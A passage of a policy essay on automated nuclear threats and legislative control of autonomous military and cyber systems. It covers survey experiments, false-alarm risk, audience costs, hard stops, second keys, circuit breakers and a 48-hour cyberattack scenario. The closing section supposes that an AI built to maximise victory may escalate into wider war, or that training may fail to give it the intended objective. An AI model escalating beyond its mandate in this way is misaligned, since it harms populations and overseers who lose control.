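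The MPs reacted differently. The last column of this table shows the researchers' estimates of the effect of automation, which differ slightly from the results of simple subtraction.

| MPs' answers | Vague warning | Non-automated threat | Automated threat | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 0.56 points, not significant |
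| Effectiveness of the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.18, significant |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% | 1.61 points, not significant |

Support among MPs for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the non-automated one, or roughly ten of the 117 MPs. Yet they did not think a nuclear attack was significantly more likely under the automated threat. This fits poorly with Schelling's logic, in which automation deters by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the system, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

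In the first experiment, members of the public put the chance of accidental nuclear use more than 13 points higher when a machine controlled the launch. This perceived risk might discourage a government from building such a system, but it could also frighten an opponent into giving way. Compared with the vague warning, both nuclear threats made people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to raise defense spending significantly and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these reactions. An aggressor could therefore win a crisis and later face a better-armed opponent, whether or not its threat was automated.

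*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the revised version published in *International Organization* in January 2026, moves the vague warning to an appendix and concentrates on the contrast between the two nuclear threats. The main results are the same, and Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". They add that their theory applies only if the target thinks there is at least some chance that the system exists and is on. Their summary for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), is less careful. Near the start, they write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first experiment clearly supports both claims.

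The experiments are good evidence that an aggressor might gain something from an automated threat. They provide much less evidence about whether requiring human approval weakens a defender's deterrence, because the human in the non-automated version was Putin acting alone, and no participant read about a threat that also needed the consent of a parliament or a second official.

### What a machine commits a state to

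A state that binds itself to retaliate after an attack must also retaliate after a mistaken report of one. In the Estonian scenario, Russian sensors that mistook an airliner for a strike aircraft could start a nuclear war. Suppose automation would halve the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 1% to 0.5%, and that an accidental war would be equally bad. Automation would then be worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of accidental war by less than 0.5 percentage points. American warning systems produced four alarms serious enough to involve senior commanders in the 18 months from January 1979. At that rate, the software would have to misjudge fewer than about one alarm in 500. Nobody knows the true risks, but few warning systems could be shown to be that reliable without being tested in a nuclear war.

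Bad data make such errors more likely. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective information that tended to confirm their fears, and its estimates contributed to a war scare in 1983. An adversary can also supply the bad data. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, notes that rivals have every incentive to flood sensors with misleading signals before a crisis and to destroy them once fighting begins. In response to Lowther and McGiffin's mention of software that plays the board game Go, O'Brien objects that such a program always knows where the pieces are.

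An automated launch system would also give hackers one more thing to exploit. In one scenario of Schneider's war games, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

Automation also deters nobody if the adversary doesn't know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Blair made the first details public only in 1993, after the country had dissolved. In 1985, Belyakov noted that the Soviet Union should tell its adversary about the system he wanted. Telling the adversary may not be enough, though, because it also has to see that the leader can't override the system, and software limits are very hard to verify. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable with a test, a public announcement or private messages. None of these proves that the leader has no hidden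 way to switch the system off, which most leaders would want.

A state that wants its retaliation to be certain has safer options than removing human approval. Submarines at sea can survive a first strike, so an attacker who destroys a capital still has to expect a response. O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, backup communications, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort like Britain's. He also doubts that Russia's new weapons change much. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo, for instance, could reach coastal targets but not the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska.

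He does want AI to help people interpret intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island.

People may also be less reluctant to retaliate than the objection assumes. Johnson cites research on the psychology of revenge suggesting that leaders readily commit to retaliation even when it would achieve nothing. An attacker who destroys several cities and expects the ratifier to stay calm and calculating is taking an enormous risk.

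These replies are much less convincing when a state threatens nuclear war on behalf of an ally. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. A human ratifier might well refuse that trade. The United States answered such doubts mainly by stationing soldiers in Europe and signing public treaties. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found in 2014 that countries with defense pacts with nuclear powers were less often the targets of violent disputes. American defense treaties need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so legislative approval helped make these threats believable.

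### Does a legislature's veto signal weakness?

A legislature's doubts are easier to observe than a leader's. An adversary can listen to the speeches, count the votes and conclude that a divided parliament will not authorize force. The state may then have to accept a worse settlement, as the bargaining example showed.

The same openness could make a threat more believable. Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who threaten force in public and then back down face political penalties at home, which political scientists call audience costs. Because these penalties discourage bluffing, an adversary should take a public threat seriously. Fearon thought democracies might therefore be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies.

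A legislative veto can weaken or strengthen a leader's threat, depending on when the legislature votes. If the leader threatens first and the legislature then refuses, the leader can blame the legislature for backing down. This makes backing down less damaging to the leader, so the original threat is less believable. If the legislature approves first, the leader loses that excuse. Asking for consent before making a threat therefore makes the threat more believable and leaves legislators freer to refuse.

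Kenneth Schultz, another political scientist, argued that opposition parties want to win office and have little reason to support a threat that they expect to end in humiliation or an unpopular war. When they do support a threat, the adversary learns that the government probably means it. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, Britain demanded that a small French force leave a fort on the upper Nile. Leading Liberals publicly backed the Conservative government, and France withdrew.

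Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a country's public is willing to fight. The country's parliament approves force 90% of the time when the public is willing and 30% of the time when it isn't. The adversary should raise its estimate to 75% after a yes vote and lower it to 12.5% after a no vote. A yes vote makes a threat more believable only because a no vote would have made it less believable, so requiring a vote can't strengthen every threat. If the parliament approved everything, its vote would not change the estimate.

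Schultz tested the two possibilities in 1999. If democratic constraints mainly weakened threats, other states should resist threats from democracies more often, but he found that they resisted less often. In 2012, however, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that the standard data contained many military incidents in which nobody had made a real coercive threat. When they limited the data to demands backed by threats, democracies did no better than other states.

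Critics have also attacked audience costs more directly. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats because they want to stay flexible, and that the public cares more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs decided them. Jessica Weeks showed that party officials or generals can hold many autocrats to their word too. The survey experiments in which Americans punished presidents for empty threats show that the mechanism can work, but Matthew Levendusky and Horowitz found that presidents lose less support if they explain that new information changed their minds.

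Congressional votes to authorize force have had mixed results. In January 1955, President Eisenhower asked for authority to defend Taiwan against China. The House approved by 410 to 3 and the Senate by 85 to 3, and China offered talks that April, although historians disagree about why. In January 1991, Congress authorized war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but the Senate vote was only 52 to 47, and Saddam Hussein stayed and fought. He may have read the close vote as weakness, but he had already ignored a huge army on his border. The evidence doesn't show that legislative approval strengthens threats or that giving a legislature a veto ruins them.

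### Can one side do this alone?

A state with survivable nuclear forces can keep humans in charge of launching them whatever its rivals do. Doing so removes one cause of accidental war with little loss of deterrence. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that the United States could make the world safer by stating its policies more clearly, setting an example and pressing for broad agreement.

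Another country's example may not persuade a government that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine, but the motive is the same as for the Soviet Perimeter system. Such a government would probably need forces that could survive an attack, or less reason to fear one, before it gave up automatic retaliation.

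Russia is a harder case because it has many survivable weapons but, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, has not pledged to keep humans in control. If it automated a threat against NATO, copying the system would be a poor response because neither side could then back down. Two systems that each had a 0.5% chance of a false launch every year would together have about an 18% chance of at least one in 20 years, and the first false launch could set off the other system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the threatened countries could instead declare that they will not back down. This would also make it harder for leaders to retreat, but people would still make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test whether this approach works.

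Their 2025 paper also proposes international limits on AI in nuclear command. Reciprocal limits would help because each side would have less reason to fear the other's AI systems. But the Arms Control Association finds that shared definitions and accountability are missing, and without them, a state that waited for proof of its rival's restraint could wait indefinitely.

Other states can observe a legislative veto over starting a war more easily than a limit on software. A state that adopts such a veto also protects itself from its own leader's private reasons for fighting, even if no other state adopts one. However, a veto that exists only on paper may achieve nothing. Russia's constitution requires its upper house to approve the use of troops abroad. On February 22, 2022, all 153 senators who voted gave their approval, and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began two days later.

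Reciprocity matters most in fast conventional combat, such as a battle between drone swarms. If both sides make an officer approve every shot, neither gains an advantage, but each has a strong incentive to cheat and little chance of being caught before the fighting starts.

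## Which forms of approval could work when there is no time to vote?

A legislature can't vote while a cyberattack is spreading through a power network, but it can decide beforehand how software may respond and require the response to end after a few days unless members vote to continue it. In between, officials can approve the steps that legislators have no time to consider. Anyone designing such a system has to settle whether the people who would suffer from a war have a say, whether the decision can be made in the time available, what happens if nobody answers, and how an opponent or the country's own leader could exploit the rule.

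### Limits set before the crisis

Deeks suggests that legislators first decide whether they want highly autonomous cyber tools. If they do, they should define when the military may use them, name the adversaries, and say which foreseeable effects they will tolerate. They should also require hard stops, which are built-in limits where a system must halt until a human authorizes it to go further. They could require that any effects be reversible and the software explainable. Deeks doubts that legislatures are good at regulating technology, but she thinks they can handle these questions because they mostly concern law and policy.

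Elected representatives could consent in advance by passing a standing authorization that limits what the military's software may do. A law might let the software disrupt servers in two named countries, forbid it to cause physical damage, and expire after a year. The software could then act within a second without waiting for a vote.

Reversibility is hard to guarantee. The owner of an interrupted server can switch it back on, but a patient may already have died at a hospital that depended on it. Software can also use the same permission thousands of times, so the law needs to limit the total number of actions as well as each individual action.

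The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, written in 2019 by outside advisers to the Pentagon, lists three technical safeguards against unintended escalation. The military could limit the type or amount of force a system may use. It could decouple AI cyber systems from one another, so that one system's reaction doesn't set off the next. Or it could require "layered authorizations for various operations". The board doesn't define the layers, but a natural reading is that more dangerous actions need consent from more senior people. A legislature could add itself as the top layer.

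Legislators would still be consenting to a crisis they can't foresee. Deeks suggests they could make their task more concrete by asking where the military has already gained access to foreign networks, since many cyber tools work only against a target that operators have studied and prepared for in advance. If legislators doubted their ability to judge the answers, they could appoint a commission of independent experts with security clearances to review the tools and report back.

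Publishing the limits would let an opponent keep its attacks just outside them, but keeping them secret would prevent voters from judging what their representatives had agreed to. A reasonable compromise is to publish the named countries and the forbidden effects but classify the exact numbers.

### Would advance consent become a blank check?

The Authorization for Use of Military Force of 2001 is a good reason to worry. Congress passed it on September 14, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, with only one vote against it across both chambers. Its main sentence let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons he determined were responsible for the attacks or had harbored those responsible.

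The White House asked for power to preempt any future terrorism, but Congress refused and tied the authorization to the September 11 attacks. Still, the law let the president decide who was covered, listed no countries, and had no expiry date. Presidents later used it in more than a dozen countries, including against groups that had not existed in 2001. When the United States began bombing the Islamic State in 2014, the executive branch claimed that Congress had already authorized the campaign, according to Just Security. Earlier that year, the Islamic State had publicly split from al-Qaeda, which carried out the 2001 attacks.

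In 2015 President Obama sent Congress a new authorization for the war against the Islamic State, limited to three years. Neither chamber ever voted on it. Members could avoid a difficult vote because the old law stayed in force without one. If that law had had an expiry date, the authority would have lapsed unless they voted to renew it.

Super (2026) points out in *A Different Approach to War Powers Regulation* that Congress may pass such authorizations before it knows that a full war will follow. The history in *Delegating War Powers* suggests that the problem is general and that how Congress authorizes force matters as much as whether it does. An authorization for autonomous systems written like the 2001 law would be worse, since the software might also determine who counted as an enemy.

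The blank-check objection is much weaker against a narrow authorization, because a president's lawyers would struggle to argue that permission to interrupt 20 servers in two countries covers an invasion. They might instead argue that the president has constitutional power to act without the statute, as Deeks notes, and a narrow law can't by itself prevent that.

Expiry dates can also become a formality, as may have happened with the Bundestag's yearly votes on German military missions. Renewal votes would be a more meaningful check if the government first had to report how often the system had acted, against whom, and how many of its targets were mistakes.

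### How stock exchanges interrupt fast software

Stock exchanges have tested a way to stop software that reacts faster than people can follow. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell about 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Automated traders were selling to one another as the number of willing buyers shrank. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, found that near the end of the fall, sales of only 1,100 contracts pushed the price down more than 1% in about half a second.

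The exchange's software then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price recovered. CME Group (2010) says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also concluded in their joint report that a pause can allow time for traders to reassess and for "algorithms to reset their parameters" (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, *SEC, CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010*, 2010).

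The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate much. It worked mainly because the software's own reactions had become part of the problem, so interrupting them was enough.

But it covered only the futures contract. Individual shares kept trading elsewhere, and some briefly sold for a penny. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, responded by approving a pause in any major stock that moved 10% within five minutes. The pause applied on every American exchange, so traders couldn't avoid it by switching exchanges.

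The United States also halts trading across the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. These halts happened four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, once just a second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and their industry advisers, concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices swung more just after reopening but the halts helped stabilize the market overall.

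On one of those four days, the market still closed 12% down because investors had a real reason to sell, which a pause could not remove. A pause in a military exchange would likewise do more to stop two programs from provoking each other than to settle a dispute between their governments.

A badly designed halt can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The regulator suspended it in the first week. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that the regulator found the mechanism had amplified the market's swings. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) describes a wave of selling and cites analysts who thought the triggers were too low and too close together. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins,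 and a commander who expects one may likewise attack while it is still possible.

Trading halts would be hard to copy in war, mainly because war has no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can stop buyers and sellers at the same moment. In a stock market, everyone also sees the same price, and a regulator can punish firms that break the rules. Exchanges can cancel absurd trades afterwards, as they did in 2010. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in warfare.

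The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty to fill this gap. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" that might combine the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous systems on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks, while surveillance continued. The paper acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the trigger. Rivals would also have to agree on the measurements during the fighting, when each side has its own sensors and a motive to misreport.

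A state can build hard stops into its own attacks without waiting for a treaty. It gives up less if the software keeps defending networks at home. But an opponent that learned where the limit was could provoke the system into reaching it and then keep attacking. The stop should therefore alert an official who can promptly authorize further attacks.

### Second keys and waiting periods

Legislators can decide which thresholds require such an official's approval. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar whom Deeks cites, suggests that a cyber weapon might find targets by itself but need human approval before attacking them. The threshold could also be entering a neutral country's network or risking physical damage. If the official does not answer, the system should not proceed. A leader could try to avoid the rule by splitting a large operation into several that each fall below the threshold, so the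 system should count related actions together.

A second key requires another official's consent. Deeks mentions a 2011 precedent in which Congress created a security fund and required the secretaries of state and defense to decide jointly how to spend it. Moving money is slower than answering an attack, so the precedent offers little evidence of whether two officials could agree in minutes. Deeks also notes that infighting under the Obama administration often delayed cyber operations that needed several agencies' agreement. One remedy is for the agencies to choose a set of responses together beforehand, so that the key-holders only have to judge whether the facts fit one of them.

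The choice of approvers matters more than their number. A second official is a weak check if the president can dismiss them, as is also true of proposals for senior officials to certify nuclear launch orders. Each approver also needs substitutes, since an opponent could otherwise block a response by cutting one person's phone line.

A mandatory delay suits actions that nobody can undo. Suppose there is a 10% chance that analysts have blamed the wrong country, and a day's investigation would reveal the mistake. Striking the wrong country would do 100 units of harm, and missing the chance to strike the right one would do 5. Waiting prevents 10 units of harm on average and causes 4.5. Striking at once would be better only if the chance of error were below about 5%.

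A mandatory waiting period can leave time for a vote, but it doesn't give anyone a say by itself. A leader could weaken it by filing requests for every imaginable target as a routine precaution, so that the wait was always over when a crisis came. To prevent this, each request should name a specific target and reason, and expire if the military doesn't use it within a few days. A waiting period is also unsuitable for weapons that must act within minutes, such as missile interceptors.

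### Force that ends without a vote

When a government has to use force before the legislature can vote, the legislature can still make any further use of force depend on its approval. The American 60-day clock was supposed to work this way, but it did not end the war with Iran in 2026.

Just Security recommends two earlier bills, the National Security Powers Act and a similar one in the House, that would automatically end funding for unauthorized hostilities without a further vote. Officials who kept spending would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids spending money that Congress has not provided. The bills would allow a president 20 days for defensive action.

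Just Security argues that even 20 days is too long and that less than a week would be enough. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and passed the 2001 authorization within three days of the September 11 attacks. These examples show that Congress can act quickly after an obvious attack. They are weaker evidence that it would do so after a cyberattack, when members may disagree for days about who was responsible.

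Super suggests that Congress could prepare by creating special committees, whose members would take turns staying in Washington, to examine a president's request. Both chambers would then vote under rules that limited debate and, in an emergency, did not require a majority of members to be present. Under *INS v. Chadha*, the committees couldn't give consent themselves. Approval could be temporary, so that the full membership would later have to agree to a longer war. The initial vote might represent the public poorly if few members were present, which is a good reason to make approval temporary.

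To stop leaders from restarting the time limit, a law could count all fighting with the same opponent within a year as one operation. Leaders can also create the emergency that excuses them from getting approval first. Before the 1991 Gulf War, according to Just Security, then deputy attorney general William Barr proposed a "bootstrap" theory that once American troops were in danger, the president could claim to be acting in self-defense.

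Cutting off funding may not stop software that the military has already bought and installed. Engineers could make the system's permission to act abroad expire unless someone renews it. A president who controlled those engineers could order them to renew it, but they would have to knowingly break the law to do so.

Legislators could also enact a war tax in advance that begins automatically when hostilities pass a set length or cost. The tax could be noticeable, as Madison wanted. In 2009 Representative David Obey proposed a surtax to pay for the war in Afghanistan, but Congress did not pass it. An automatic tax would not require members to vote for it during a war, although they could still repeal it.

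The tax would do little to restrain a short conflict. If a war cost $30 billion and Americans filed 160 million tax returns, the average bill would be about $190 and would arrive months later. A cyber operation might cost too little for anyone to notice. The tax is better suited to long wars, and it gives taxpayers a reason to object but no vote.

### The designs compared

| Design | Do cost-bearers have a say? | Time it suits | If nobody answers | How someone could exploit it |
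|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing authorization | Yes, through legislators, before they know the crisis | Any, even fractions of a second | The system acts within its limits until the authorization expires | An opponent poses as a named adversary; a leader stretches the wording |
| Human confirmation at a threshold | Only by setting the threshold | Minutes | No action | An opponent stays below it; a leader splits up the operation |
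| Hard stop | Only by setting the limit | Any | The system stays halted | An opponent provokes the stop, then keeps attacking |
| Second key | Depends on who holds it | Minutes to hours | No action | A leader appoints a loyalist; an opponent cuts off the key-holder |
| Mandatory delay | No, unless a vote follows | Hours to days | The action goes ahead, unless it also needs consent | A leader starts the clock early; an opponent uses the time to prepare |
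| Approval afterwards | Yes, once force has begun | Immediate action, with a vote in days | Force ends | A leader restarts the clock or presents losses as a reason to continue |
| Automatic war tax | They pay but do not vote | Long wars | The tax begins | A leader relabels the war; legislators repeal the tax |

Only a standing authorization gives the public a say and still allows a response within seconds, but it also depends most on legislators' foresight. The other forms of approval are most useful in situations that legislators did not foresee.

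### A cyberattack over 48 hours

Suppose a country's legislature has authorized an autonomous cyber defense system for one year. The authorization names two adversaries, one of them State X. The system may interrupt up to 20 servers in the named countries during any one campaign of attacks, as long as the effects are reversible. It may not cause physical damage. Late on a Friday night, someone attacks the country's electricity network.

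| Time | What happens | What the system may do alone | Where it must stop, and who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | Hostile code reaches computers that control substations | Block traffic and isolate computers at home | No approval needed inside the country's own network |
| Minute 5 | The system traces the attack to 12 servers in State X and three in a neutral country | Interrupt the 12 servers in State X | It must leave the neutral servers alone unless a duty officer and a foreign ministry official both agree |
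| Hour 2 | The attackers move to 30 other servers in State X | Interrupt eight of them, reaching the limit of 20 | Hard stop; the cyber commander and an independent key-holder may together allow up to 20 more |
| Hour 6 | The military proposes destroying transformers in State X with code it planted earlier | Keep defending at home | A 24-hour wait begins; legislators receive the evidence and an independent estimate of losses on both sides |
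| Hour 30 | The wait ends | Keep defending at home | The legislature may vote on the proposal; without a yes vote, the transformers are off limits |
| Hour 48 | The emergency period ends | Keep defending at home | All interruptions abroad end unless the legislature has voted to continue them |

At minute 5, the foreign ministry official could call the neutral government and ask it to disconnect the three servers, which may be better than approving an attack. This could take an hour, and home defenses would have to cope with the incoming attack through those servers until then.

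Pressure to skip the wait would grow if the power failed at hour 10 and people began to die. But destroying State X's transformers would punish State X without restoring electricity at home, so that strike could usually wait a day. The harder case is an attack that the country can stop only by damaging the computers directing it. The law could let the leader and the independent key-holder approve the smallest action that would end the physical harm, subject to the same 48-hour deadline. Leaders would be tempted to describe every strike as necessary to stop an attack. Super suggests requiring a president who relies on an exception to certify under penalty of perjury that its conditions hold.

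The wait also gives State X time to find and remove the planted code. If analysts were right to blame State X, the country might lose a useful weapon, but if a third state had imitated State X's methods, the delay would have prevented an attack on the wrong country.

The 48-hour deadline is shorter than the three days Congress took in 2001, although members had to write that law from scratch. A prepared text that they could only accept or reject would save time. The attackers might disrupt transport and communications to keep legislators from meeting, because the counterattack would then end automatically. A single 24-hour extension, signed by the independent key-holder, would reduce this incentive without letting the leader continue indefinitely.

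None of these rules binds State X. Its software might treat the loss of 12 servers as an attack and respond much more severely within seconds. The limits keep one side from adding to the escalation, and they give both governments time to talk if State X's response is also limited.

### Writing the losses into the AI's objective

An alternative is to make the AI count what the population would lose. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that a system built to maximize its chance of winning may escalate because that looks like the best immediate move, even if it leads to a wider war. Designers could instead have the system subtract expected deaths, destruction and taxes from any gains. It could then weigh these losses in every decision, however fast, and could also count foreign losses, which national votes tend to neglect.

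Someone has to choose how heavily the AI counts these losses, and a leader who wanted war could lower that weight without telling the public. Like the sheltered leader in the bargaining example, the AI would then reject settlements that the population would prefer to war. Even with the right weight, the AI might badly underestimate the losses, or training might fail to give it the intended objective.

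A better objective would still help with the many small choices no person has time to review, and it could make an AI adviser more willing to suggest a settlement. But the people whose losses the system counted would not have agreed to the war, and they would have no way to refuse if the system miscalculated.
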